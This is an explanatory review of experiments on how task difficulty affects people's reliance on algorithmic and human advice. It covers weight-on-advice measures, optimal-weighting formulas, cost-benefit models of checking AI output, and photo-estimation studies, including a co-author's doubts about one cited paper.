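# Task Difficulty and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice in Experiments

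## How the experiments measure difficulty and reliance

Reliance on algorithmic advice is how much people act on the recommendations of a computer system, which can be anything from a simple statistical formula to a modern AI model. Psychologists and computer scientists study it in experiments where people work on a problem, receive advice and decide how to use it. Several of these experiments have found that people rely more on the advice as the problem gets harder. For example, when people estimate the size of a crowd in a photograph, they close a larger share of the gap between their own estimate and the algorithm's if the crowd is in the thousands than if it is a few dozen. Other experiments have found no effect or the opposite effect.

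People may sensibly rely more on an algorithm to count a large crowd after weighing their own likely error, and the time a proper count would take, against the algorithm's likely error. A person who can count thirty heads almost exactly may be off by a thousand in a packed stadium, where a proper count would take hours. But people may instead be following a rule of thumb, such as "this is hard, so let the computer do it", without knowing how accurate the computer is on hard tasks. The rule works as long as the algorithm stays accurate on those tasks. If the algorithm also gets worse, the rule makes people rely on it most where it is least reliable. Which explanation an experiment supports depends largely on how it defines reliance and difficulty.

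### The judge-advisor system

*Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995) introduced the judge-advisor system, the usual format for these experiments. The participant is the judge, and the advisor is the human or machine that gives the advice. The judge answers a question alone, sees the advisor's answer, and then answers again. The judge can keep the first answer, adopt the advice or settle somewhere in between.

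Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) ran a typical experiment in *Algorithm appreciation*. Participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, read that either an algorithm or a group of other people had estimated it at 163 pounds, and guessed again. They rated their confidence after each guess. An accurate final guess entered them in a raffle for $10, which gave them a reason to use advice they believed in. Without the first guess, researchers could not tell whether a participant who finally answered 163 had followed the advice or would have said 163 anyway.

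From the three numbers, researchers compute the weight on advice, the share of the distance from first answer to advice that the judge moves:

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

Suppose the first guess is 100, the advice is 200 and the final answer is 150. The judge has moved 50 out of a possible 100, so the weight is 0.5. Staying at 100 would give 0 and adopting 200 would give 1.

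The weight can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If a judge's first guess is 100 and the advice is 200, a final answer of 220 gives a weight of 1.2, and a final answer of 90 gives −0.1. Logg and colleagues set anything above 1 to 1 and anything below 0 to 0. Some other researchers take absolute values of the numerator and denominator, so the judge who retreated to 90 gets the same weight as one who moved a tenth of the way towards the advice. When the first guess already equals the advice, the formula divides by zero and researchers have to drop the trial. This matters when comparing difficulty levels, because good advice and a good first guess coincide more often on easy items. First guesses close to the advice are also a problem, since a judge who moves from 198 to 200 on advice of 200 gets a weight of 1 for a trivial correction.

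Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, explain that an alternative is to report the plain difference between a person's answers before and after advice. This would mislead in a comparison of easy and hard items. Someone who goes from 40 to 45 on advice of 50 has shifted by 5, and someone who goes from 1,000 to 2,000 on advice of 3,000 has shifted by 1,000, but both have moved halfway to the advice.

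Dividing by the distance between the first guess and the advice does not fully remove its effect on the weight. Pálfi and colleagues describe two accounts of how people react to advice far from their own view. Under social judgement theory, people tend to reject opinions that seem extreme to them. Under a stimulus-response account, more distant advice moves people further, but each increase in distance adds less movement. Both imply that the weight falls as the distance grows. First guesses vary more on hard items and so tend to be further from the advice, which should lower the weight. Any rise in the weight with difficulty therefore occurs despite this effect.

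Researchers often use a weight of 0.5 on the advice as a benchmark, because averaging the judge's estimate with the advice is the most accurate policy when the advisor is a random member of the same population as the judge. The next section covers the right weight for an algorithm that is better or worse than the judge.

Algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion describe how reliance on an algorithm compares with reliance on a human, rather than the total amount of reliance. Algorithm appreciation, which Logg and colleagues named, means giving more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's than to equal advice labelled as human. Algorithm aversion means giving an algorithm's advice less weight than equal human advice, often after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. The name comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which used it for people's preference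 for human forecasters over more accurate statistical ones. Suppose the weight on an algorithm's advice rises from 0.4 on easy items to 0.6 on hard ones, while the weight on human advice rises from 0.3 to 0.5. Reliance on the algorithm has risen by half, but algorithm appreciation has stayed at 0.1. An experiment can therefore show no effect of difficulty on appreciation even though participants relied on the algorithm much more when the task was hard.

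### Other measures of reliance

Weight on advice can be calculated only when answers are numerical. Many experiments with AI advice use a fixed set of answers, such as whether a hotel review is genuine or which species a bird belongs to. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 such studies and collected their measures of reliance. The simplest are the agreement fraction, which is how often the final answer matches the AI's, and the switch fraction, which is how often people who initially disagreed with the AI switched to its answer. Neither accounts for whether the advice was right.

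Overreliance does. It is the acceptance of wrong advice, usually as a percentage of the trials on which the advice was wrong, and underreliance is the rejection of right advice. If an AI errs on 20 trials out of 100 and a participant ends up with its wrong answer on 8 of them, overreliance is 40%. Definitions vary, however. The formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix counts only the cases in which a right first answer became wrong because of the advice, and divides them by all trials on which person and AI at first disagreed. If 5 of the 8 errors were switches of that kind, and there were 25 disagreements in all, the same participant comes out at 20%. (The appendix also prints the formula for weight on advice upside down.)

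The rates of overreliance and underreliance have to be read together. A person who accepts all advice has 100% overreliance and no underreliance. If difficulty raises overreliance, it may lower underreliance by more, and the person may be better off overall. Discrimination, the ability to give more weight to good advice than to bad, would distinguish careful weighing from blanket acceptance.

The usual overreliance figure can also rise with difficulty while people's use of advice stays the same. On a question with two possible answers, a person who starts out wrong and gets wrong advice will normally stay wrong, and counts as overreliant although the advice changed nothing. This happens more often on hard items because people start out wrong more often. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures that avoid this problem, proposed by Max Schemmer and colleagues in 2023. Relative AI reliance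 is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they start out wrong and the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their own answer when they start out right and the AI is wrong. Ten of the 22 studies take this approach.

Other experiments measure reliance by whether people delegate the task. Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to act as a business-school admissions officer and forecast how well students had done. Participants chose whether their own forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their pay, which was $1 for every forecast within five percentiles of the truth. A single choice covered all ten forecasts, so it could not vary with the difficulty of a single student's case. Testing for that variation would require offering the choice separately for each student. Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju also studied reliance through decisions to delegate,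 with 611 online participants, in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*.

Choosing a source differs from moving towards its advice. Logg and colleagues point out that people can accept that another judgement is probably better than their own and still follow their intuition. They also object to having people choose between themselves and an algorithm, because a person who keeps the task may distrust algorithms or may just be overconfident, and the choice alone doesn't show which.

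Willingness to pay measures reliance in money. Experimenters ask participants the most they would pay to see the advice or to have the AI do the task. If a right answer earns $1, and a participant expects to be right 60% of the time alone and 80% with help, the help is worth about 20 cents plus the value of any effort saved. Participants normally get the offer before they see the advice, so their answer, like the decision to hand over the task, depends on what they expect of the algorithm and not on how plausible a particular piece of advice looks.

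### Ways of making a task hard

Experimenters make tasks harder in several ways, and these do not all have the same effects. A harder task may lower people's accuracy when they work without advice, take more effort to answer correctly, or make the advice harder to check.

Adding items to a counting task makes it harder both to find the answer and to check an algorithm's answer. A person can count thirty people in a photograph and check an algorithm's answer of 30 the same way. With three thousand people, an exact count is impractical, whether to find the answer or to check the algorithm's.

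Blurring an image removes information. People guessing a stranger's weight from a blurred photograph put in no more effort than people with a sharp one, and perhaps less, but their guesses are likely to be worse. Looking at the photograph for ten more minutes would not improve their guesses or their ability to judge the advice.

Making a maze bigger enlarges the search space, so people need more time to solve it or to check the exit an AI proposes. All the information is still on the page, and a patient person can find the exit of a large maze as surely as that of a small one. People who accept a wrong exit on a large maze could have caught the error by taking the time to check.

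When experimenters make a question harder by requiring rarer knowledge, such as by asking about an obscure river instead of a famous one, effort makes little difference because participants either know the answer or don't. If they can't use outside sources, they have little to check the advice against.

Studies of explainable AI, meaning systems that give reasons for their output, often make a task harder by adding variables. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), these studies treat four variables as low complexity, eight as medium and twelve as high, although a medical dataset may have hundreds. Extra variables give people more to read and can also hide the AI's mistakes. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) notes that people find an AI's errors harder to identify and correct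 as complexity rises.

Complexity in this sense is a property of the task, regardless of who does it. Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2023), in *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle*, measure it by counting the pieces of information a person must process, the steps required, and any changes in either during the task. For example, predicting whether a defendant will reoffend from seven facts and an AI's prediction involves eight pieces of information and three steps. By this count, a blurred photograph is as complex as a sharp one, and an AI's explanation makes a task more complex even if it helps. Complexity is therefore a poor measure of task difficulty, which here means how often, or by how much, unaided people get an item wrong.

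### Hard for whom

Task difficulty is also distinct from perceived difficulty, which is how hard people say an item is. People do not see their own error rate, so if they adjust their reliance to difficulty, they must use an impression of it, which can be too high or too low. Experimenters measure perceived difficulty with ratings, or less directly with confidence and time spent. The timing of a rating matters. Logg and colleagues asked participants how difficult it had been to judge a person's weight only after the second guess, when the advice could already have influenced their answer.

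AI difficulty is how often, or by how much, the AI gets an item wrong, and it can differ from how difficult the item is for people. A larger maze is harder for people, but a search program can solve it as reliably as a small one. Blurring a picture, however, removes information for both people and software. In many experiments, the researchers set AI difficulty themselves by writing the advice. For example, they may give the true answer every time or make the "AI" wrong on trials they choose. Seven of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed simulated the AI in some such way. If the advice is always correct, AI difficulty is zero, and relying on the advice more for hard items improves accuracy, whatever participants' reasons. Such an experiment can show that reliance rises with task difficulty, but not whether people would rely less on an algorithm that also made more errors on hard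 items.

Most research on reliance does not address difficulty. Salimzadeh and colleagues reviewed 127 articles on human-AI decision making published between January 2019 and August 2022 and found only three that had considered complexity in designing their tasks. Raees and Papangelis, who searched the literature up to December 2025, still find that researchers often leave difficulty out when they measure reliance. Among the explainable-AI studies tabulated in the 2025 survey, only one reported how complex its task was. Comparing results across studies cannot isolate the effect of difficulty, because a bird-identification task and a loan decision also differ in their stakes and in what participants already know. The evidence therefore has to come from the fairly small number of experiments in which researchers gave people easier and harder versions of the same task.

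## When harder tasks justify more reliance

To judge whether people are right to rely more on advice as a task gets harder, researchers need a benchmark, which is the amount of reliance that would give the best expected result at each level of difficulty. When the answer is a number, such as the size of a crowd, people can move their estimate part of the way toward the advice, so the benchmark is the best weight to give the advice. When the answer is either right or wrong, such as the exit of a maze, people must accept, check or ignore the advice, and the benchmark is whichever of these has the best expected result.

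### The best weight on an estimate

Suppose a person's estimates typically miss the truth by $s_h$ and an algorithm's by $s_a$ (strictly, these are the standard deviations of their errors). Suppose also that neither tends to guess too high or too low, and that the person's error on an item gives no clue to the algorithm's. If the person puts a weight of $w$ on the advice, the error in the final answer is $w$ times the algorithm's error plus $1-w$ times the person's own. The average squared error is then

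$$w^2 s_a^2 + (1-w)^2 s_h^2$$

This is smallest where its slope is zero, which happens when $w s_a^2 = (1-w) s_h^2$. Solving for $w$ gives the best weight on advice:

$$w^* = \frac{s_h^2}{s_h^2 + s_a^2}$$

A person who is as accurate as the algorithm should give its advice the usual benchmark weight of 0.5. If their accuracy differs, the right weight depends only on the ratio of their errors. Someone whose errors are twice as large as the algorithm's should give its advice a weight of 0.8, whether they are typically off by 10 people or by 1,000.

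| Item | Person's typical error | Algorithm's typical error | Best weight on advice | Typical error at that weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 5 | 0.80 | 4.5 |
| Hard for the person only | 30 | 5 | 0.97 | 4.9 |
| Harder for both to the same degree | 30 | 15 | 0.80 | 13.4 |
| Harder for both, but more so for the algorithm | 20 | 40 | 0.20 | 17.9 |

More reliance on the algorithm makes sense for the item that is hard only for the person. When the person's and the algorithm's errors both triple, the best weight on the algorithm's advice stays at 0.80, even though the person is much less accurate. When the algorithm's errors grow faster than the person's, the person should rely on it less, even though the item is harder for them too.

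Relying too much on the algorithm can increase error far more than relying too little. Someone who kept the weight at 0.80 on the item that is hard only for the person would have a typical error of 7.2 instead of 4.9. Someone who trusted the algorithm on the last item because it was hard, and gave the advice a weight of 0.97, would have a typical error of about 39, compared with 20 if they had ignored the advice.

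The level of reliance matters as well as the change. Suppose that people put a weight of 0.3 on advice for easy items and 0.5 for hard ones, and that the errors of both person and algorithm triple on the hard items. The best weight is 0.80 for both kinds of item, so the added difficulty gives people no reason to rely more on advice. But they were already relying on it too little, and the increase cuts their typical error on the hard items from 21.5 to 16.8. People in an experiment can therefore become more accurate by relying more on advice for hard items, even if they do so for a bad reason.

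### When errors are related

People and algorithms often work from the same information and may make similar mistakes. Both might miss people standing behind others in a dense crowd, for example. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, give the general formula for the best weight, which in the present notation is

$$w^* = \frac{s_h^2 - \rho s_h s_a}{s_h^2 + s_a^2 - 2\rho s_h s_a}$$

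Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two sets of errors. It is 0 if they are unrelated, which reduces the formula to the simpler one, and 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion. A positive correlation shifts weight towards the more accurate source. With typical errors of 20 for the person and 40 for the algorithm, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the best weight on advice from 0.20 to 0. With errors of 10 and 5, the same correlation raises it from 0.80 to 1.

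The best weight on the advice reaches 0 when the correlation equals the ratio of the smaller error to the larger, here 20/40. This happens, for example, when the algorithm's estimate is the person's own plus random noise, so that it adds nothing useful. At higher correlations the best weight is negative, and the person should move away from the advice. As Radchenko and colleagues explain, two highly correlated estimates tend to err in the same direction, with the less accurate one further from the truth. The gap between them then shows which way to correct the better estimate. The teaching notes *Combination of Forecasts* point out that if the two sources are equally accurate, the best weight stays at 0.5 at any correlation below 1.

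Correlation between the person's and the algorithm's errors complicates comparisons between easy and hard items. If both make errors three times as large on the hard items, and the correlation between their errors rises from 0 to 0.5, the best weight on advice goes from 0.80 to 1. People would then have reason to rely more on the algorithm even though its accuracy relative to theirs had not changed.

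A consistent tendency to guess too high or too low also affects the best weight. Radchenko and colleagues present a version of the formula, from earlier work by Gibbs and Vasnev, that accounts for this. Suppose the algorithm has a typical error of 15 and also undercounts by 20 on average, while the person has a typical error of 30 and no such bias. The best weight on the algorithm falls from 0.80 to 0.59. If both undercount by 20, it stays at 0.80, because no weighted average of the two estimates can remove a bias they share.

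The formulas also assume that overestimates and underestimates of the same size do equal harm, and that large errors do disproportionate harm. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review, reports that the best weights can change considerably when errors in one direction do more harm than errors in the other. Someone planning the exits for a stadium, for example, would probably rather overestimate the crowd.

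### Where the weighting formula comes from

The formula is best known from economic forecasting. In *The Combination of Forecasts*, Bates and Granger (1969) combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, weighting each set by its past errors. They found that the combination could have a lower average squared error than either set alone. Wallis (2011), in *Combining Forecasts*, remarks that it might have seemed odd that mixing a forecast with a worse one could improve it. In Bates and Granger's analysis, combining fails to help only when one forecast is already the best possible, and the other then gets no weight.

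Statisticians had worked on combining estimates long before forecasters took up the subject around 1970. According to Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, Laplace derived a formula for combining two estimates in 1818 but concluded that he could not use it without knowing how the errors were distributed. In 1961, Halperin published a method of combining estimates that minimised squared error. The forecasters seem not to have known of this work.

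Forecasters soon found that the best weights for combining forecasts are hard to estimate from data. Clemen describes a 1974 comparison by Newbold and Granger in which weights based on estimated correlations did badly, and ignoring the correlations worked better. In a later competition covering 1,001 economic series, researchers tried two ways of combining forecasts, and the simple average did better than the more elaborate one.

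Participants in a reliance experiment usually have much less information than these forecasters, and may have seen few or none of the algorithm's answers. For them, a weight near 0.5 is defensible even if the formula gives 0.80, so a weight below the benchmark is weak evidence of poor judgement. Whether people change their weight in the right direction, once they have had a chance to learn that the algorithm's relative accuracy has changed, is more informative.

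### Accepting, checking or ignoring advice

Averaging is no use in a maze, since the point halfway between two proposed exits is probably a wall. A person who receives a proposed exit can accept it or spend time checking it. Checking pays when

$$e \times q \times L > c$$

where $e$ is the AI's error rate, $q$ is the chance that a check catches an error, $L$ is the loss from an error and $c$ is the checking cost. The left side is the loss that a check prevents on average. All amounts have to be in the same units, so the time and effort of a check need a price.

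Suppose an error costs $100. On an easy item, a check costs $2 and catches 90% of errors, so checking is worthwhile if the AI is wrong more than about 2% of the time (2/90). On a hard item, a check costs $8 and catches 50% of errors, so checking is worthwhile only if the AI is wrong more than 16% of the time (8/50).

If the AI is wrong 5% of the time on both items, people should check the easy item and accept the answer to the hard one. Checking the easy item saves 4.5 on average and costs 2, while checking the hard item saves 2.5 and costs 8. This behaviour is sensible, but the usual measure of overreliance would make it look bad, because people would accept 100% of the wrong advice on hard items and only the 10% that their checks miss on easy items.

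If the AI is wrong on 40% of hard items, accepting its answers without checking them becomes a mistake. The average loss is 40 without a check and 28 with one, of which 8 is for the check itself and 20 is for the errors it misses. Someone who checks would still accept half of the wrong advice.

These calculations assume that people know the error rate and how good their checks are, that checking never leads them to reject a right answer, and that fixing an error takes no effort. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) drops the last assumption. In its model, a worker who catches an error has to redo the task, which takes effort and may fail. If redoing a hard item takes effort worth 10 and succeeds 85% of the time, catching an error is worth 75 instead of 100, and the AI's error rate has to exceed about 21% before checking is worthwhile.

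The worker can also ignore the AI and do the task alone from the start. On the same hard item, the average loss from this is 25, with 10 from effort and 15 from the chance of failure. If the AI is wrong 40% of the time, working alone is better than accepting its answer (a loss of 40) or checking it (33). If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, accepting its answer is by far the best option, with a loss of 5.

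Huang and colleagues show that the best choice can switch abruptly between working alone, accepting advice and checking it. A worker who is slightly slower at a task, or slightly better at catching errors, may be best off with a different one of these approaches. A sudden jump in reliance as a task gets harder therefore does not by itself mean that people have stopped thinking.

The effort saved can justify more reliance on harder tasks even when the AI's accuracy falls faster than the person's. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a worker succeeds on 95% of fairly easy tasks and the AI on 93%, while on tasks of medium difficulty the figures are 75% and 65%. A success is worth 14 more than a failure. For a worker of average speed, accepting the AI's answer to an easy task loses 0.28 through lower accuracy but saves 0.5 in effort, a net gain of 0.22. On a task of medium difficulty, it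 loses 1.4 and saves 2.5, a net gain of 1.1. A worker who is too poor at finding errors for checking to be worthwhile would therefore do better to accept the AI's answers in both cases, and would benefit more on the harder tasks.

The worker's employer might prefer a different choice. Huang and colleagues' main argument is that employers usually lose more from an error than workers do, while workers do most of the work to prevent it. The same conflict arises in experiments. Participants who earn a few cents for a right answer may reasonably accept advice even when researchers, who score only accuracy, count accepting it as a mistake.

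Huang and colleagues also apply their model to a doctor reading chest X-rays. Working alone on 38 cases, the doctor matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 17 of them. With the AI's help, the doctor did so in 15, and the AI alone did so in 14. The doctor took about a third less time per case on average with the AI. Huang and colleagues infer from these figures that the doctor caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. The difference of two cases could easily be chance, but the example shows why accuracy alone is not enough to judge whether someone used advice well.

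*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulated 400 people who repeatedly chose between the same three options while learning how good the AI was. On harder tasks, checking took more effort and caught fewer errors. The paper measured overreliance as the average error that people accepted unchecked, counting a wrong answer as 1 and a partly right one as 0.5. The average rose from 0.03 on easy tasks to 0.12 on hard ones with a good AI, and from 0.07 to 0.28 with a poor AI.

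Some of this overreliance would occur even if everyone chose perfectly. When accepting an AI's answer is the best option, but the AI is right only 80% of the time, partly right 10% and wrong 10%, people will still accept an average error of 0.15. Biswas therefore prefers to measure regret, which is how much people lose compared with the best available choice. On hard tasks, users of the good AI had more regret than users of the poor one (0.44 against 0.17), even though they accepted less error. A rise in overreliance with difficulty is weak evidence that people are making worse decisions.

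### Three explanations for the same pattern

People who rely more on advice for hard items may be comparing their own accuracy with the algorithm's. They expect their own errors to grow more than the algorithm's, so they move closer to its answer. This comparison requires some idea of their own accuracy, which they may not have.

People may also rely more on AI advice for harder tasks to save effort. Hard items take longer to solve and often longer to check, so people settle for an answer that is probably good enough, even if they don't think the AI is more accurate than they are.

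This explanation comes from research on how people choose a method for making decisions. Beach and Mitchell proposed in 1978 that people weigh each method's costs and benefits, and a follow-up paper, *Problem solving strategies* (1978), described this as choosing the strategy with the greatest expected net gain. Testing such a theory required a way to measure mental effort. *Effort and Accuracy in Choice* (Johnson and Payne, 1985) broke strategies into small steps, such as reading a value or comparing two values, and counted the steps each strategy required.

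*Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1986) used this method to simulate ten strategies for choosing between options. Some shortcuts were nearly as accurate as a full comparison and took far fewer steps. When time was short, several were more accurate, because time was likely to run out before a full comparison was finished. In two experiments, participants' choice of strategy largely matched what the simulation had identified as efficient. Payne, Bettman and Johnson later developed the theory in a book, *The Adaptive Decision Maker* (1993).

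*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) applies the same reasoning to AI advice and tests it with mazes. Other researchers had attributed overreliance to cognitive biases, such as a tendency to stick close to the first answer people see. Vasconcelos and colleagues object that people do override computers when it matters and is easy. For example, few people would send an auto-suggested reply to an important email from their boss. They also point out that an AI's explanation will not encourage checking if reading it takes as much work as doing the task. But if an explanation makes a hard task easy to check, people should accept fewer wrong answers.

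The third explanation is that people defer to the machine when a task is hard, as a rule of thumb. They may have learned this rule where it works well, such as with calculators, which are as reliable with long numbers as with short ones. Johnson and Payne's simulations show how such a rule can fail elsewhere. One shortcut they tested, treating all possible outcomes of a gamble as equally likely, was quite accurate when the probabilities were similar but much less accurate when they varied widely.

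All three explanations predict more reliance on hard items in an ordinary experiment, but they differ in what should happen when researchers change the conditions:

| Explanation | The AI becomes less accurate on hard items | Pay for accuracy rises | Errors become easy to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing relative accuracy | Reliance on hard items falls | Little change | People give less weight to bad advice and more to good |
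| Saving effort | People keep accepting advice until checking or working alone pays, then rely on it less | People check more and accept less wrong advice | People check more and accept less wrong advice |
| Fixed rule | No change | No change | Little change |

The two formulas give different predictions about pay. The best weight on an estimate does not depend on how much a good answer is worth, although better pay might lead people to take more care over their first estimate. In the checking formula, the value of a right answer does matter. If the loss from an error on the hard item rises from 100 to 400, checking becomes worthwhile once the AI's error rate exceeds 4% instead of 16%, so a person using an AI that is wrong 5% of the time should start checking. Making errors easier to see has a similar effect. If checking the hard item becomes as easy and reliable as checking the easy one,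 it is worthwhile at an error rate of about 2%.

Lowering the AI's accuracy is the best test for a fixed rule, but only if participants learn of the change. Huang and colleagues consider workers who believe that an AI is right 70% of the time when the true figure is 65%. These workers delegate too much to it, even though their choices are sensible given their belief. In an experiment, they would look just like people following a fixed rule. Researchers can tell the two groups apart by stating the AI's accuracy on hard items, or by showing participants enough correct answers to work it out.

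Raising pay tests the effort explanation only when extra effort can improve the answer, as it can with a maze but not with a blurred photograph. If participants rely on advice for a blurred photograph just as much after a pay rise, that is not evidence against the explanation.

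## Estimates from clear and blurred photographs with human advice

The claim that people rely more on advice when a task is hard comes from research on human advisers. *Effects of task difficulty on use of advice* (Gino and Moore, 2007) reported this result from two studies in which participants estimated a person's weight from a photograph. The photograph was clear in the easy version of the task and blurred in the hard one. The advice was the estimate of another participant facing the same task, according to *Do we listen to advice just because we paid for it?* (Gino, 2008).

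Earlier studies had mostly found that people give advice too little weight. Gino and Moore concluded that this holds for easy tasks, but that people give advice too much weight on hard ones. According to the abstract of their working paper, reprinted in Resource Connection's blog post *Effects of Task Difficulty on Use of Advice* (2006), the pattern was the same whether participants received advice automatically or had to seek it out. In *How Investors Do (or Don’t) Take Advice*, a summary of the working paper for investors, LeCompte mentions 61 participants, mostly university students, and adds that people if anything paid more attention to advice they had sought.

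### Why the weight should have stayed the same

Gino and Moore called the change in the weight judges gave to advice a mistake because the advisers were no better informed than the judges. A blurred photograph makes the judges' and advisers' estimates worse to the same degree, so the best weight on the advice stays at 0.5.

This benchmark is unusually reliable because an adviser drawn at random from the same population is, on average, as accurate as the participant, however hard the task is. With an algorithm, researchers have to measure its errors before they can say how much people should rely on it. The benchmark also holds if blurring leads everyone to make similar mistakes, such as guessing too low.

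However, missing the benchmark by a moderate amount adds little error. Suppose judges and advisers are typically off by 10 pounds with a clear photograph and by 30 with a blurred one, and their errors are unrelated. If judges gave advice a weight of 0.3 for clear photographs and 0.7 for blurred ones, their typical error would be 7.6 pounds instead of the best possible 7.1 on the clear photographs, and 22.8 instead of 21.2 on the blurred ones. If they ignored the advice, they would be off by 10 and 30, so overweighting a peer's advice to this extent is still much better than ignoring it.

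One objection to the benchmark is that judges and advisers who are equally good on average can differ a lot as individuals. *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025) had students estimate the distances between European capitals, with advice from people who had made the same estimates in a pretest. The students' own estimates were off by 64% on average and the advice by only 43%, mainly because a few students were wildly wrong. The worst student was off by 458% on average, compared with 146% for the worst adviser. People who suspect that their own estimates are wildly wrong should give advice a lot of weight, and a hard task may make more people suspect this. But by the same reasoning, people who are better than average should give advice less weight. If everyone knew their own accuracy, and errors were unrelated, the average weight would be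 at most 0.5, so an average above 0.5 would still be too high.

### Why people might rely more on a peer

LeCompte reports that Gino and Moore explained their result in terms of confidence. A hard task makes people less confident in themselves and more confident in others, and an easy task does the opposite. A person looking at a blurred photograph can tell that their own guess is poor, but may not consider that the adviser saw the same image.

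On this account, people compare their own accuracy with the adviser's but misjudge the adviser's. A fixed rule of deferring on hard tasks would lead to the same behaviour here. Reminding participants that the adviser saw the same blurred photograph would help to separate the two explanations, since it should lower reliance only among those making the comparison. Saving effort is a less likely explanation, because looking longer will not sharpen the picture.

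*Seeking advice* connects the finding with another account, in which people give their own opinions extra weight because they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. On a hard task they have fewer reasons of their own, which could explain why they stop underweighting advice. It is less clear why they would overweight it, since equally poor reasons for both estimates would suggest averaging them.

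### The missing data and the failed replication

The evidence for Gino and Moore's result is now in doubt. On the website Many Co-Authors, Francesca Gino's co-authors report who collected the data for their joint papers and who has had access to it. In an entry last updated on November 25, 2024, Moore writes that he believes Gino collected, entered and analysed the data for the two studies in this paper. He reports that he never had access to the raw data from either study and does not have the data needed to reproduce the published results.

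Moore also links to a replication that "fails to confirm the results", and says he is unsure what to think about the truth or replicability of the paper's claims. He does not say that anyone altered the data. His entry does not include the replication's size or results. A large replication that found an effect close to zero would be strong evidence against the original claim, but a small one might have missed a real effect.

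The 2007 paper is better treated as the source of a hypothesis than as evidence for it, because its result is in doubt and a co-author could not reproduce it.

### Coins in a glass

Wang and Du (2018), in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, ran a similar experiment with 94 people recruited in the library of Shandong Normal University in China. Participants estimated the number of coins in a glass from each of six photographs. The researchers randomly assigned 49 participants to blurred photographs and 45 to clear ones. Everyone received a notebook worth about 80 cents for taking part and could earn another for an estimate within 10% of the true number.

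Participants practiced on two photographs and then learned the actual number of coins. Next they estimated the number of coins in all six main photographs and answered five questions about their confidence, such as whether they thought their estimates were near the true values. They then saw the advice and estimated again. Finally, to measure trust, Wang and Du asked them five similar questions about the quality of the advice.

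| | Blurred photographs | Clear photographs | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on advice | 0.45 | 0.36 | just under 0.05 |
| Confidence in own estimates (0 to 6) | 3.01 | 3.52 | 0.04 |
| Trust in the advice (0 to 6) | 3.40 | 3.37 | 0.87 |

Participants gave more weight to advice when the photographs were blurred. The p-value, which is the chance of a difference at least this large if blurring had no effect, was just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The difference was also small compared with the variation between people, as the standard deviation within each group was about 0.2. These figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.17, so the true effect could be anywhere from negligible to about twice the measured one.

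First estimates from blurred photographs tended to be further from the advice, which could distort the weight on advice. Wang and Du adjusted for this distance, and the effect was significant with or without the adjustment. A more basic problem is that the blurring may not have made the task harder. First estimates were less accurate with blurred photographs, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Participants with blurred photographs were less confident, so there is better evidence that the task felt harder than that it was harder.

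Wang and Du attribute the effect to this loss of confidence. They used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Blurring lowered confidence by 0.50 points, and each extra point of confidence went with 0.05 less weight on advice. The estimated effect through confidence was therefore 0.025 (0.50 × 0.05), a little over a quarter of the 0.09 gap between the groups. This path was barely statistically significant, and the combined path through confidence and trust was not significant. After accounting for both, 0.06 of the gap remained, which was not distinguishable from zero either. Lower confidence plausibly explains part of the effect, but the experiment does not explain the rest.

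The trust scores conflict with half of Gino and Moore's explanation, that hard tasks raise people's confidence in others. If they did, trust in the advice should have been higher with blurred photographs, but the two groups' scores were almost identical.

### Was the extra reliance a mistake?

Wang and Du's participants may have been right to rely more on advice for the blurred photographs. In an earlier study in the same paper, Wang and Du set the advice at 20% above or below the true number of coins. They do not say whether they used the same rule here, but if they did, the advice was equally accurate for both groups, and blurring could increase only the participants' own errors. For example, someone who is typically off by 20% with a clear photograph and 40% with a blurred one should raise the weight on such advice from 0.5 to 0.8.

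In the earlier study, participants' average estimate was also too low for all six photographs, by 8 to 177 coins. If people underestimate and the advice errs in both directions, they have another reason to give the advice more weight.

Participants' beliefs about the adviser also matter. Wang and Du report from an informal survey that most participants thought the adviser was the experimenter. They mention this when discussing their other two studies, but if participants in the blurred-photograph study thought the same, relying more on the advice was reasonable. An experimenter would probably know how many coins were in the glass even when the photograph was blurred.

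Blurring the photographs raised the average weight on the advice from 0.36 to 0.45, so people did not rely on it too much, even by the 0.5 benchmark for a random peer. Like Gino and Moore, Wang and Du found that people give advice more weight when a task is harder, but their results do not support Gino and Moore's claim that people give advice too much weight on hard tasks.

Other differences in Wang and Du's paper were larger than the effect of blurring. In a third study, 104 people estimated coins with advice from someone described as either a trained expert or an untrained novice. The average weight on advice was 0.51 for the expert and 0.20 for the novice, a gap more than three times as large as the one between blurred and clear photographs. The expert's advice was also more accurate, so the label may not account for the whole gap. In the first study, which had no practice photographs,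 the average weight was 0.24, compared with 0.36 for the clear photographs in the second. That difference was also larger than the effect of blurring, and could be due to the change in procedure or simply to a different group of people.

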